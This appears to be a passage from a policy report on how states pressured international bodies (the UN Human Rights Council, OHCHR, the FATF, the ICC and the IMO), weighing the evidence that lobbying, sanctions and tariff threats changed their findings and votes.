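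In early December the Guardian reported that Saudi Arabia had used "incentives and threats" to defeat the resolution. It cited political officials, diplomats and activists with knowledge of the lobbying. The article alleged that Saudi Arabia had warned Indonesia that it would make it harder for Indonesians to travel to Mecca. It also reported that Togo had announced around the time of the vote that it would open an embassy in Riyadh and receive Saudi money for counter-terrorism. Both countries abstained on the inquiry's renewal in 2020 and voted against it in 2021.

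The alleged warning to Indonesia threatened a specific penalty involving access to Mecca, which matters greatly to a Muslim-majority country, but the claim depends on anonymous sources. Togo's announcement was public, but it did not connect the money with the vote. Many of the people who objected to the result were campaigners and diplomats who had wanted the inquiry to continue. The 2017 letter makes their claims more credible because it shows that Saudi Arabia had already linked trade to a decision on the same subject, though it does not show what Saudi officials told Indonesia or Togo four years later.

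A change in the Council's membership explains part of the result. The Council had renewed the inquiry in 2020 by 22 votes to 12, with 12 abstentions. China, Russia and Cuba joined in January 2021 and all voted against renewal, probably without needing Saudi persuasion. The inquiry would have survived if two governments had voted for it instead of against it, but it would still have ended if Indonesia and Togo had abstained, as they had in 2020. Saudi lobbying could have been decisive if it also influenced other governments.

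Common Dreams (2021) reported that Saudi Arabia rejected the experts' findings. The National (2021), a newspaper in the United Arab Emirates, argued that the group had ignored Iran's supply of arms to the Houthis, who used them to attack Saudi Arabia. This is a fair complaint about the group's scope, although other UN reports had covered the shipments. It is a better argument for widening the inquiry than for closing it, particularly as the group was also investigating the Houthis.

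The vote stopped the experts from investigating later attacks and from adding to the evidence against the people they had identified, while the war continued. It did not withdraw what they had already published. In December 2021 about 60 organisations asked for a new investigation, according to Peoples Dispatch's *Rights organizations call for renewed probe into possible war crimes in Yemen* (2021), but the group has stayed closed. UN staff still verify violations against children in Yemen, and their 2026 report includes American air strikes that killed 30 children. That work does not cover adult victims or replace a general inquiry into the war.

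### The delayed report on Xinjiang

The Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR) is part of the UN secretariat. The General Assembly created the High Commissioner's post in 1993. The office can publish its own assessments without a vote by governments, but it cannot make a state admit its investigators.

In September 2018 the High Commissioner, Michelle Bachelet, asked China for unrestricted access to its regions because she was concerned about allegations that it had detained large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang. Three years later she said she had made no progress on access and that her office was finalising an assessment of the information it had, according to *breaking down the UN's Xinjiang report*, an explainer by ISHR, a human rights organisation in Geneva. In December 2021 her spokesman said he expected to publish the assessment within weeks. It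 appeared on 31 August 2022, minutes before Bachelet's term ended, according to CSW's *UN alleges China may have committed crimes against humanity in Xinjiang* (2022).

There is good evidence that China tried to prevent publication. In July 2022 Reuters reported on a letter, then circulating among diplomats in Geneva, in which China asked Bachelet to withhold the assessment and warned that publishing it would damage cooperation between her office and member states. In August Bachelet confirmed that about 40 governments had written to ask her not to publish. Western governments and campaigners were pressing her to publish. She said she was under "tremendous pressure to publish or not to publish" and that neither side would determine her decision.

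A request to withhold a report is lobbying rather than a threat. The warning about cooperation comes closer to indirect pressure because OHCHR depends on governments for access, though the letter did not specify a penalty. China also controlled whether Bachelet could visit Xinjiang, which she had wanted to do since 2018. In January 2022 the South China Morning Post reported, citing unnamed sources, that China had asked her to hold back the report until after the Beijing Winter Olympics and would then let her visit. She went in May. If the sources were right, China was offering access in return for a delay, much as Iran later set conditions for inspections.

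The delay also had more ordinary causes. OHCHR exchanged information with China throughout the work and published China's response with the assessment, according to OHCHR's *UN Human Rights Office issues assessment of human rights concerns in Xinjiang*. Giving an accused state time to correct errors is good practice. Bachelet could reasonably have wanted to see Xinjiang before publishing. But neither reason fully explains why a report that her spokesman had expected within weeks took more than eight months, including three after her visit. Amnesty International's *Accountability needed for crimes against humanity in Xinjiang* (2022) called the delay "inexcusable".

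OHCHR's assessment of Xinjiang found that the Chinese authorities had committed "serious human rights violations" while applying counter-terrorism and counter-extremism policies that discriminated against Uyghurs and other Muslims, according to Radio Free Asia's *UN human rights chief issues damning report on Chinese abuses in Xinjiang*. It concluded that arbitrary detention there might amount to crimes against humanity. OHCHR based the assessment on interviews, including 26 with former detainees, and on China's own laws, policies and data. The assessment does not use the word genocide, as the American government had done, but lawyers may have left it out because the legal test is very demanding. Nobody has published an earlier draft that would show whether officials softened the conclusions. China replied that its measures were lawful counter-terrorism and that the allegations were disinformation.

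In October 2022 Western governments proposed that the Human Rights Council debate the assessment at its next session, without asking members to endorse the findings or set up an inquiry. The Council still rejected the motion by 19 votes to 17, with 11 abstentions. It would have passed if two of the governments that opposed it had voted in favour. The Council had voted down only one earlier proposal, the Yemen resolution a year before.

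Evidence of pressure is weaker for this vote than for the report's publication. Diplomats described intensive Chinese lobbying, but no letter from China linking the vote to a loan or trade agreement has become public. China's ambassador argued that any developing country could be the next target, which may have been enough to persuade governments that did not want the Council to examine their own conduct. Governments that depend on Chinese loans may also have voted with China without receiving a warning, which would be a sign of China's influence rather than of indirect pressure.

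The Council's refusal to debate OHCHR (2022) damaged the finding much less than the earlier attempt to prevent publication could have. The report is still in the UN's digital library, and governments and courts can cite it whether or not the Council discusses it. The vote denied the report the attention of a formal debate and made it harder to build support for a full inquiry, but members could propose a debate again.

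### Russia and the Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets international standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. The G7 group of large economies created it in 1989 without a founding treaty. Its members, mostly governments, review one another's laws and enforcement and decide by consensus. The FATF puts countries with serious weaknesses on a "grey list" for closer monitoring and those it considers most dangerous on a "black list".

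Being listed can be expensive, although the lists are not binding sanctions. Business Insider reported that if the FATF blacklisted Russia, banks, investment firms and payment processors would have to make additional checks on transactions with it, and members could impose further countermeasures. Russia would join North Korea, Iran and Myanmar on the blacklist.

The FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023, a year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Ukraine then asked the FATF to put Russia on one of its lists, and members were due to meet in June. In May, Bloomberg reported that Russia was threatening to disrupt defence and energy deals with India and other countries unless they helped block the listing. The report, which The Japan Times (2023) carried, relied on documents Bloomberg had seen and on officials in NATO countries.

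Russia warned India that further action by the FATF could put several projects "under threat", according to The Wire. They included cooperation between the Russian oil company Rosneft and India's Nayara Energy, Russian arms exports, joint aviation projects and work at the Kudankulam nuclear power plant. Business Insider also mentioned a railway corridor. Neither the Indian nor the Russian authorities answered Bloomberg's request for comment on the documents.

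Russia also contacted more than half a dozen countries in the weeks before the June meeting, including Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates, according to Bloomberg Línea's *Russia Lobbies Mexico, MidEast to Stave Off New FATF Restrictions* (Nardelli, 2023). A Russian state agency warned Mexico of "serious difficulties" in projects with the oil company Lukoil and in introducing Russia's Mir payment cards. According to the article, Russia reminded Malaysia in another document how much Russian petroleum and aluminium it imported, and said that supplies of helicopters and fertiliser might be at risk.

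If genuine, these documents would be strong evidence, because they are the accused state's own words. But Bloomberg quoted and described them without publishing them in full, and the officials who discussed them came from countries that supported Ukraine. The later report adds some support because it describes similar approaches to several governments, which a single doubtful document could not account for.

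It is harder to tell whether Russia was threatening its partners or predicting what would happen to them. Blacklisting would make it more difficult to pay for oil, weapons or a nuclear reactor even if Russia wanted every project to continue, so a Russian official could truthfully warn India that its projects were in danger. Ambassador Mulford had similarly presented his warning to India over Iran as a forecast of what Congress would do. The reminder to Malaysia about its imports looks more like a threat, because Russia could decide whether to keep supplying them. Russia was asking both governments to judge a question about financial crime by its effect on their trade.

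The FATF kept Russia suspended in June 2023 but did not put it on the grey list or the blacklist. Russia had wanted to avoid a listing, but its warnings may not have been necessary. Under the consensus rule, a small number of objectors can stop a listing, and China, a close partner of Russia, is a member. India, also a member, was a major buyer of Russian oil and arms, so it had reason to oppose a blacklisting even without the warnings.

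Members could also have had technical objections to listing Russia, even without being threatened. The FATF normally lists countries for weaknesses in their controls on illicit money, and its 2019 review of Russia had been fairly favourable. Ukraine had to persuade members that Russia's conduct since the invasion, including its dealings with Iran and North Korea, justified a different approach.

FATF members discuss such proposals in private and do not publish a tally, so outsiders cannot check whether India or Mexico changed its position. The Human Rights Council's recorded votes do show which governments changed position between 2020 and 2021. At later meetings, including in October 2025, the FATF kept Russia's suspension in force and again left Russia off both lists.

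## United States sanctions on the International Criminal Court

Russia feared the FATF's blacklist because banks avoid anyone on it. The United States keeps a sanctions list with a similar effect, which it has used against the International Criminal Court (ICC). The court tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. The United States has never joined it, so it has no vote there and no dues to withhold. Between February 2025 and August 2026 it put 13 of the court's officials on the list, and on 9 October 2026 it added the court itself.

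### The quarrel over jurisdiction

The Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the court, lets it try members' nationals for crimes committed anywhere, and people of any nationality for crimes committed on a member's territory. Afghanistan is a member, so the court can in principle try an American soldier for torturing someone there, even though the United States has not joined. Palestine became a member in 2015 (Human Rights Watch, 2026), and the court claims the same power over Israelis for crimes in Gaza, although Israel has not joined either.

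American governments of both parties reply that a treaty cannot bind a country that has not accepted it, and that the court should try only its members' nationals. The court's defenders answer that the Statute places no duty on the United States as a state. They argue that any country may try a foreigner for a crime committed on its soil without the consent of the foreigner's government, and that Afghanistan shared this power with the court when it joined. A stronger American argument is that Washington cannot negotiate with an independent prosecutor as it did with Kabul, which agreed to leave the discipline of American troops to American courts. The court may act only when national authorities are unwilling or unable to, but its own judges decide whether that is so.

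The United States has not applied its principle consistently. The Jewish Press' *US Sanctions Entire International Criminal Court in The Hague* (2026) notes that in 2023 the Biden administration gave the court evidence of Russian war crimes in Ukraine. Russia is not a member of the court, and its case against President Vladimir Putin also rests on where the alleged crimes took place.

### The Afghanistan decisions, 2019–2021

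In November 2017 the court's prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda, asked three judges for permission to investigate crimes in the Afghan war. Her suspects included the Taliban, Afghan government forces, and American soldiers and CIA officers accused of torturing detainees. In September 2018 national security adviser John Bolton, who had led the campaigns against Bustani and ElBaradei, threatened to bar the court's judges and prosecutors from the United States, freeze their money there and prosecute them. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo announced visa bans in March 2019, and in early April the United States revoked Bensouda's visa. On 12 April, almost 17 months after her request, the judges unanimously refused it.

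The judges' reasons do little to dispel suspicion. They accepted that there was a reasonable basis to believe crimes within the court's jurisdiction had taken place, and that national courts were not dealing with the potential cases. They refused to authorise an investigation because they thought it would not serve "the interests of justice", a ground on which the court had never before turned down a prosecutor. They cited the age of the events, the difficulty of preserving evidence, poor cooperation from governments, political changes in Afghanistan and other key states, and the court's limited resources. On this reasoning, a government can improve its chances of escaping investigation by refusing to cooperate, though depriving the court of evidence in this way is different from threatening a judge.

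There are other plausible explanations for the refusal. The judges rejected the whole request, including the part about the Taliban's crimes, which they had no reason to reject if they only wanted to placate Washington. The court had also recently seen two of its most prominent defendants acquitted, Jean-Pierre Bemba in 2018 and Laurent Gbagbo in January 2019, so the judges had reason to avoid cases they might not be able to finish. The visa revocation probably came too late to affect the decision, since the judges had been considering the request for more than a year. Bolton's threats came early enough, but no draft or testimony shows that they influenced anyone.

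On 5 March 2020 five appeals judges unanimously reversed the decision and authorised the investigation. They held that the first three judges should not have weighed the interests of justice at that stage, and that their reasoning was in any case cursory and speculative. The appeals judges ruled against the United States despite facing the same American threats, now backed by a visa revocation. That September the United States imposed financial sanctions on Bensouda and a senior colleague, Phakiso Mochochoko. President Joe Biden later rescinded them (Financial Express, *US imposes fresh sanctions on ICC*, 2026).

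Bensouda's successor, Karim Khan, announced in September 2021 that he would concentrate on the Taliban and the Afghan branch of Islamic State and give other suspects, including the Americans, lower priority. He cited the scale, gravity and continuing nature of those two groups' crimes and his limited resources. The choice was defensible, since the Taliban had retaken Kabul the month before, but it also removed the court's main dispute with the United States, its most powerful opponent.

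Direct pressure is a weak explanation for Khan's decision, because Biden had lifted the sanctions almost six months earlier. Deterrence is harder to rule out, because Khan knew what had happened to Bensouda and that another president could do the same to him. But in 2024 he sought warrants for Israeli leaders, which was bound to anger Washington, so he was evidently willing to take that risk in at least one case. He never formally closed the inquiry into American conduct, and the United States later demanded that the court do so.

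### Sanctions on named judges and prosecutors

In November 2024 the court issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, Yoav Gallant, over alleged crimes in Gaza, and for a Hamas leader. On 6 February 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14203, which declared the court's attempts to prosecute "protected persons" a national emergency. The term covers Americans as well as citizens and lawful residents of allies that have not consented to the court's jurisdiction, according to National Law Review's *U.S. Sanctions the International Criminal Court Itself*, a guide for companies. The order also bars the court's employees and their immediate families from entering the United States unless the secretary of state makes an exception, according to Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Trump issues executive order sanctioning International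 Criminal Court (ICC)*.

The United States sanctioned Khan immediately, then judges and other prosecutors in stages. The State Department linked several of them to particular rulings. According to Jewish Virtual Library's summary, it listed Kimberly Prost of Canada in August 2025 for authorising the Afghanistan investigation, and Nicolas Guillou of France that same month for approving the warrants for Netanyahu and Gallant. Prost's decision was more than five years old. Two judges sanctioned in June, Solomy Balungi Bossa of Uganda and Luz del Carmen Ibáñez Carranza of Peru, had sat with her on that appeal, so the United States had sanctioned three of the five judges who reversed the 2019 refusal to authorise the investigation.

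The clearest case came in December 2025. On the 15th, the court's appeals judges rejected an Israeli appeal about how the prosecutor must notify states of an investigation, a procedural question on which judges could easily disagree. Three days later, Secretary of State Marco Rubio sanctioned two of the judges, Gocha Lordkipanidze of Georgia and Erdenebalsuren Damdin of Mongolia. His statement, quoted in Common Dreams' *ICC Slams New US Sanctions on Judges as 'Flagrant Attack'* (2025), listed "voting with the majority in favor of the ICC's ruling against Israel's appeal" among the reasons.

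The sanctions are much stronger evidence of state pressure than the anonymous accounts of budget threats against the OPCW, because a minister published the penalty, the names of those sanctioned and the vote they were sanctioned for. Every judge due to hear the next Israeli motion could see that voting against Israel might bring the same penalty.

In August 2026 Rubio sanctioned the court's president, Tomoko Akane of Japan, and Abdoulaye Seye, a Senegalese trial lawyer. According to The Straits Times' *US sanctions International Criminal Court president, senior lawyer*, Seye belonged to the team that sought the warrant for Netanyahu and was a candidate in the next election of judges. Sanctioning a candidate also puts pressure on the governments that vote, because a judge under American sanctions is difficult to pay and insure. Akane was sanctioned even though she had been one of the three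 judges who refused to open the Afghanistan investigation in 2019.

### How many officials

Reports of how many people the United States has sanctioned range from nine to 17, partly because they count different things. Under the 2025 order, the United States listed 13 court officials (nine judges, the prosecutor, his two deputies and Seye) before targeting the court itself.

| Date | Added to the list | Court officials, running total | All names, running total |
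|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Prosecutor Karim Khan | 1 | 1 |
| June 2025 | Judges Alapini-Gansou, Bossa, Hohler and Ibáñez Carranza | 5 | 5 |
| July 2025 | Francesca Albanese, a UN human rights expert | 5 | 6 |
| August 2025 | Judges Guillou and Prost; deputy prosecutors Nazhat Shameem Khan and Niang | 9 | 10 |
| September 2025 | Three Palestinian human rights organisations | 9 | 13 |
| December 2025 | Judges Damdin and Lordkipanidze | 11 | 15 |
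| August 2026 | President Akane; trial lawyer Seye | 13 | 17 |

The State Department's figure of 17 "persons" includes Albanese and the three organisations, while Human Rights Watch's figure of nine covers only judges. *US sanctions International Criminal Court's president, official* (Turan, 2026) gives ten officials before the August 2026 listings, but there were eleven. Akane told the UN General Assembly in November that there were 13, according to Yeni Safak's *ICC chief says US sanctions seek to 'obstruct course of justice'*. Some reports say "current and former" officials because the court's members removed Khan from office in July 2026 for serious misconduct and serious breach of duty. Including Bensouda and Mochochoko would bring the total since 2020 to 15.

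### What a listing does

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) maintains the sanctions list. When OFAC lists a person or body, Americans must freeze any property they hold that belongs to the listed party and may not supply that party with money, goods or services. The sanctions can also harm a judge in The Hague who owns nothing in the United States, because banks and companies elsewhere follow the list too. A European bank that sends a dollar payment through New York for a listed customer can be liable for causing an American bank to break the rules. OFAC can also list a foreign company for giving a listed person material support. Many firms therefore find it safer to drop listed customers.

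Akane said in December 2025 that the sanctions had disrupted officials' financial transactions even in European countries that belong to the court, according to Dawn's *ICC chief says sanctions won’t change handling of cases* (2025). Some judges said the sanctions had left them and their families "wiped out economically and socially". Khan reportedly lost access to his work email and bank accounts (JNS, *Trump admin imposes sanctions on four ICC officials*). JNS concluded in August 2025 that the court's work had "largely been stymied", which was an exaggeration. The court's judges rejected Israel's appeal that December, and the trial of former Philippine president Rodrigo Duterte opened in The Hague in November 2026.

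Listing the court itself extends these prohibitions to its rent, salaries and suppliers. To delay the effect, OFAC issued four general licences, which are standing permissions for transactions it would otherwise prohibit. The broadest lets the court receive its members' contributions, pay staff and keep its ordinary contracts until 7 April 2027. The other three, which have no stated end date, cover telecommunications and office software, pensions, and the care of nine detainees, including Duterte. The software licence makes the threat to the court's computers less immediate than some reports suggest, though OFAC can presumably revoke it. None of the licences covers dealings with individually listed people, including the 13 officials.

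### The court's defences

The court began preparing before October 2026. It moved its office computers from Microsoft software to open-source alternatives and made new arrangements for banking and health insurance, according to Financial Express. It also dropped a French insurer and gave employees some of their 2026 pay early, according to Infokava's *ICC under US sanctions* (2026), a digest of reports by the Associated Press and JusticeInfo, a news site on war crimes trials. Japan, the member that contributes the most, also paid its annual dues early.

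Banking services are harder to replace than software. The court's members are considering whether the European Central Bank could hold its money, and diplomats hope for an answer by mid-February 2027. The court's registrar, who runs its administration, has asked the European Union to prepare its blocking statute, a law meant to shield European companies from other countries' sanctions. The statute might reassure a supplier that does all its business in Europe, but a bank that needs dollars could still decide that breaking European law would cost it less than losing access to the New York banking system.

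The sanctions have also harmed people outside the court. The director of its Trust Fund for Victims said that a medical project had been delayed by more than a year after a partner organisation withdrew because of the sanctions.

### From judges to member states

By late 2025, the United States had made three demands of the court and its members, which an unnamed Trump administration official described in a Reuters report carried by TRT World. It wanted the members to amend the Rome Statute so that the court could not investigate Trump or his senior officials, and it wanted the court to drop its investigations of Israeli leaders and formally end the one into American troops in Afghanistan. If they refused, Washington might sanction more officials and the court as a whole. The official said there was "growing concern" that the court would pursue the president and others in 2029, after he leaves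 office.

By then, American strikes on suspected drug boats had killed more than 80 people in the Caribbean and the Pacific. The official would not say whether the strikes were a reason for the demand. The court's two deputy prosecutors said they had received no request to investigate American actions regarding Venezuela.

JURIST's *US to seek dismantling of International Criminal Court, Rubio announces* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Rubio promised to take the court apart "brick by brick, if necessary". Only the court's members can dissolve it. According to the Zoryan Institute's *Rubio’s threat to dismantle the International Criminal Court is doomed to fail* (2026), the State Department therefore planned to urge members to withdraw and to press countries that work with the American military or are protected by it.

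On 9 October, Rubio explicitly linked the issue to defence, saying he expected allies that "rely on American service members for their defense" to "rein in this rogue court" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Hits International Criminal Court With Sweeping Sanctions*, 2026). This is on-the-record issue linkage by a minister, although he did not say that any country would lose troops or weapons.

After sanctioning judges for their rulings, the United States is now using the temporary licence as an ultimatum to 125 member governments to change what judges may rule on. According to a State Department fact sheet reprinted in Tulsa Today's *International Criminal Court Sanctions* (2026), the 180 days are meant to give members time to show "meaningful progress" on American concerns, and the US government may adjust the licence depending on whether they succeed. Rubio said he had "structured this action"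 so that members could negotiate and present a solution.

Seven countries decided to leave the court in the year before the November 2026 meeting: Niger, Burkina Faso, Mali, Venezuela, Chad, Nauru and Tajikistan. Human Rights Watch accepts that not all of these decisions can be traced to American pressure. Tajikistan gave notice after failing for a second time to arrest Putin during a visit, which suggests that Russia had more influence on that decision than the United States did. Diplomats told the Associated Press that both the United States and Russia were lobbying some members hard to withdraw.

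### The American case and the court's reply

Rubio defends the sanctions as protection for Americans who never accepted the court's authority. "Either the ICC will end its threats, or we will end the ICC," he said in October, as reported in Ynet's *'History will judge'*. In the State Department's August 2026 statement, *Advancing the United States' Campaign to Address the Threat*, he called it a "corrupt and fatally politicized supranational court" that had exceeded its mandate. Trump has described the aim differently, saying that Rubio was seeking to "defend Bibi [Netanyahu] and various other people". Netanyahu thanked them both and called the court "a political body".

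The court answered that the October measures were "an attempt to obstruct the course of justice" and an assault on the rule of law. It also appealed to its members, saying its fate "now rests also in the hands of the States that created it". Akane had told them in December 2025 that judges would "never accept any kind of pressures from anyone" on how they interpret the Statute or decide cases.

In December 2025, Rubio sanctioned two judges for how they decided an appeal by Israel. Israel was using the court's own process for hearing objections to its jurisdiction and procedure, which is also open to countries that have not joined. A country that disputes a court's jurisdiction can reasonably withhold cooperation, and the United States may decide who uses its banks. It also never promised to respect this court's independence, as members of the OPCW and the IAEA did with their inspectors. But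 even if its jurisdictional argument is right, penalising judges for their votes is an attempt to win that argument by pressuring the court.

*US Sanctions Against ICC President Tomoko Akane* (2026), a statement by the campaign group No Peace Without Justice, argues that the sanctions are a crime under Article 70 of the Rome Statute. The article covers intimidating the court's officials and retaliating against them for their work, so the text strongly supports this argument. But to act on it, the prosecutor would have to charge American officials, which is what the US government says it fears. The sanctions also face seven lawsuits in American federal courts, one of them brought by three ICC judges.

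The sanctions have not visibly changed any ruling. The warrants for Netanyahu and Gallant still stand, and the appeals judges ruled against Israel after at least three of the court's officials and several of its judges had already been sanctioned. If the sanctions deterred prosecutors from opening cases or lawyers from becoming judges, that would be much harder to see.

### The members' meeting of November 2026

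The court's member states met in The Hague on 30 November. They had planned to meet in New York, but American sanctions and visa restrictions would have kept out the court's president and some delegates and campaigners. *Governing Under Siege* (Jimenez Martinez, 2026) reports that the organisers also cut the session from 11 days to eight. The agenda included the sanctions, the 2027 budget and the election of six of the court's 18 judges.

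According to the Associated Press, talking points circulating among diplomats included ending the court's power to prosecute sitting heads of state. Diplomats also discussed exempting soldiers on international missions, including American troops, but thought members were unlikely to give blanket immunity to all nationals of non-member states. An exemption for heads of state would protect Putin as well as Netanyahu. Shortly before the meeting, the leaders of the United States, Russia and China adopted a declaration expressing concern for state consent and the immunity of officials.

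The Netherlands, which hosts the court, was reportedly discussing concessions directly with Washington. ABC Color's *Países Bajos alerta de 4 meses “cruciales” para proteger a la CPI* (2026) cites The Rights Forum, a Dutch campaign group, whose diplomatic sources said the talks covered immunity for heads of state and a bar on prosecuting nationals of non-members. Such a bar would end the cases against Israeli leaders, who are wanted for crimes on Palestinian territory. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, did not comment on the report. He told the meeting that any solution must not undermine international law or the Rome Statute, and that the four months to 7 April would be "crucial".

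Members cannot amend the Statute by April. Two-thirds of them must approve an amendment, and seven-eighths must then ratify any change to the court's basic jurisdiction. JusticeInfo estimates that a vote could come in December 2027 at the earliest. By April, governments could instead commit to seeking an amendment, or agree on a statement "clarifying" when the court should act. Judges would not have to follow such a statement, but they would know that the governments that fund and elect them had adopted it under threat.

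Campaigners and some politicians urged members not to bargain at all. Pieter Omtzigt, a former Dutch member of parliament, wanted them instead to open accounts for the court at European central banks and apply the blocking statute. On 2 December Ireland's attorney general, Rossa Fanning, speaking for all 27 EU countries, demanded that the United States lift the sanctions immediately. He also said the temporary licence left room for diplomacy. ABC Color's *La UE se declara dispuesta a adoptar “todas las medidas necesarias”* (2026) reported that he declared the EU ready to take "all necessary measures" to protect the court but announced none.

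## Tariff threats and the shipping emissions vote, 2025–2026

In October 2026, Rubio told allies to rein in the International Criminal Court without saying what would happen to those that refused. He had been much more specific a year earlier, when he and other cabinet members announced that countries supporting a planned charge on ships' emissions could face tariffs, port fees, visa restrictions and sanctions on their officials. A week later, members of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, voted to postpone the decision on the charge.

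The vote was about whether to adopt a rule, not whether anyone had broken one, so it was not a finding. It still matters for verification, because inspectors can only find that a state has exceeded a limit if governments have set one. Member states often set and revise such limits in the same organisation that later judges compliance, and they might do the same with limits on computing power in an AI agreement. A government that gets a limit weakened or delayed has less need to influence the inspectors afterwards.

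### The Net-Zero Framework

The Net-Zero Framework is a draft amendment to Annex VI of MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships. It would apply to ocean-going ships of more than 5,000 gross tonnage, which emit 85 per cent of international shipping's carbon dioxide (IMO, *Marine Environment Protection Committee, 83rd session (MEPC 83), 7-11 April 2025*, 2025). The amendment would set two limits on the greenhouse gases that a ship's fuel produces per unit of energy. The easier limit would require a cut of 4 per cent in 2028 and 30 per cent by 2035, and the stricter one 17 per cent, rising to 43 per cent (Gabbatiss, *Q&A*, 2025). The owner of a ship that misses the easier limit would have to pay $380 per tonne of excess emissions or use surplus credits from cleaner ships. An owner whose ship meets only the easier limit would pay $100 per tonne. Researchers expected the charges to raise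 $11–12 billion a year at first, for a fund that would reward cleaner fuels and help poorer countries.

### From a vague threat to named penalties

In April 2025 the IMO's environment committee approved the draft by 63 votes to 16. The EU, China, India and Brazil voted for it, while Saudi Arabia, Russia and other oil producers voted against. About 25 states abstained, including Pacific island states, which wanted a stronger measure. The United States had walked out of the talks that week and threatened unspecified "reciprocal measures" against states that agreed to a charge, according to Lloyd's List's *Last minute US intervention at IMO threatens to derail climate negotiations*. The threat had little visible effect, since the draft won 80 per cent of the votes cast.

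The committee was due to adopt the framework formally in October, and the American government spent the months before that organising against it. In July the State Department brought federal agencies together to plan how to defeat it, and in August it formally approached 108 governments, according to *How Trump pushed countries to postpone a shipping carbon tax*, a Bloomberg report reprinted by India Seatrade News. The same month, Rubio, Lutnick and two other cabinet secretaries put IMO members "on notice" in their *Joint Statement on Protecting American Consumers and Shipping Industries*, writing that they would "not hesitate to retaliate" if their effort to stop the framework failed.

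On 10 October Rubio, Energy Secretary Chris Wright and Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy listed the penalties they were considering. S&P Global's *IMO member states delay green bunker talks by a year* (2025) reported that these included higher port fees, a ban on ships entering American ports and investigations into anti-competitive practices. Global Trade Review's *Momentum on landmark IMO net-zero deal “fading” after talks postponed* also reported visa restrictions and commercial penalties in government contracts. The secretaries promised to protect American interests by "imposing costs on countries if they support the NZF".

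In 2025, the officials who would help impose the penalties announced them in advance and said which decision would trigger them, which is unusually strong evidence of issue linkage. Ambassador Mulford had phrased his earlier warning to India only as a forecast.

Diplomats also allege that Americans made private threats. *Trump officials accused of bullying tactics to kill a climate measure* (Friedman, Bearak and Smialek, New York Times) cites nine diplomats from the United States, Europe and developing countries, who requested anonymity for fear of retribution. They said that Rubio had personally called officials in small Caribbean and Latin American countries to promise retaliation. A European diplomat said that Americans had warned the Philippines that its sailors would lose the right to dock in American ports, and had told a Jamaican negotiator that he would never be able to visit the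 United States again. The European diplomat's examples are second-hand, but European Commission officials similarly told Politico that Americans had personally targeted European negotiators (Mathiesen, Gavin and colleagues, 2025, *US accused of threatening EU diplomats in bid to kill shipping rules*).

The White House and two departments strongly denied that American officials had made personal threats or intimidated diplomats, although they acknowledged derailing the deal. The denial is hard to reconcile with their public position, because senior officials confirmed that they had warned of visa restrictions and of sanctions on officials who sponsored "activist-driven climate policies". If an American did threaten the Jamaican negotiator, the threat applied that announced policy to an individual.

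### The October vote

The committee met in London from 14 to 17 October. On the eve of the vote, President Trump posted that the United States would not stand for a "Global Green New Scam Tax on Shipping" and would not comply with it. Hoffmann and Bhatt's *IMO Net-Zero Framework vote delayed by one year after chaos session* reports that adopting the framework required a two-thirds majority of the Annex VI parties, but a motion to adjourn needed only a simple majority. Schuler's *IMO Delays Vote on Global Shipping Carbon Tax by One Year* (2025) reports that Singapore proposed a 12-month delay and Saudi Arabia called for a vote on it. Brazil had just asked for a vote on the framework itself. *A year's delay for shipping's decarbonisation*, by the campaign group Seas At Risk, reports that the IMO's lawyers advised that procedural motions come first.

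The adjournment passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions and eight members absent, according to *IMO to delay Net-Zero Framework vote for one year* (Lloyd's List). It would have failed if four supporting governments had voted against it.

On paper, delaying the decision was harder for opponents than blocking adoption, which would have taken only a little over a third of the votes. But a government that had supported the framework in April could vote for more time without openly repudiating it. Brazil argued that there was no real difference between delay and rejection, because waiting a year would make the framework's dates obsolete and force members to renegotiate them.

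It is uncertain whether the framework would have passed if Brazil had got its vote. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025) reported a strong possibility that it would have lost. Seas At Risk says the Americans turned to procedural tactics midweek because they lacked the votes. Both accounts could be true if delegates changed their minds in the last two days.

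### Which governments moved

S&P Global and CIMAC's *Extraordinary IMO MEPC meeting fails to adopt Net Zero Framework* (2025) identify the most important changes of position.

| Governments | April 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| China, India, Panama | Backed the framework | Voted to delay |
| Japan, South Korea, Greece, Cyprus | Backed the framework | Abstained |
| Some Pacific island states | Abstained | Spoke for the framework |
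| Brazil, Britain, most EU members | Backed the framework | Voted against delay |
| Saudi Arabia, Russia, Iran | Opposed the framework | Voted to delay |

The two votes are not perfectly comparable, because 103 countries took part in April and 127 in October. Some governments that voted for delay had not taken a public position before.

Singapore's role is surprising because its own compromise proposal had been the starting point for the April text. It told the meeting that the IMO needed more time and was "choosing between unity and division". Saudi Arabia said the organisation could not adopt the framework as "a divided house". Vanuatu's climate minister, Ralph Regenvanu, said his country had come "in reluctant support" and called the delay unacceptable. It is harder to establish what China, India and Panama told the other delegations. The IMO will not release a formal record until the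 adjourned session resumes and finishes, according to the *IMO MEPC/ES.2 Meeting Summary* (2025) from LISCR, Liberia's ship registry.

### Whether the threats changed the result

Researchers at University College London, who wanted the framework adopted, published two different assessments that month, both carried by India Shipping News. *Adoption of the IMO NZF delayed* treated the changes of position as evidence that the American threats had worked. *Post-mortem on IMO's Net Zero Framework discussions*, written after another week of talks, still called American and Saudi pressure "central" but described the full explanation for the shift as "difficult to decompose". The second assessment is sounder, because a change of vote after a threat could have several causes.

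Considerable evidence suggests that the threats contributed to the adjournment. The framework's main terms had hardly changed since April, while the threats had become much more specific. Some delegates told Argus Media that the adjournment owed more to "outside pressures" than to concerns about the text (*IMO meeting fails to adopt GHG pricing*, 2025). Wright said afterwards that he had spoken to officials in about 20 countries and had recruited Rubio and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to call others. American officials had an interest in exaggerating their success, but the diplomats who blamed them gave the same explanation.

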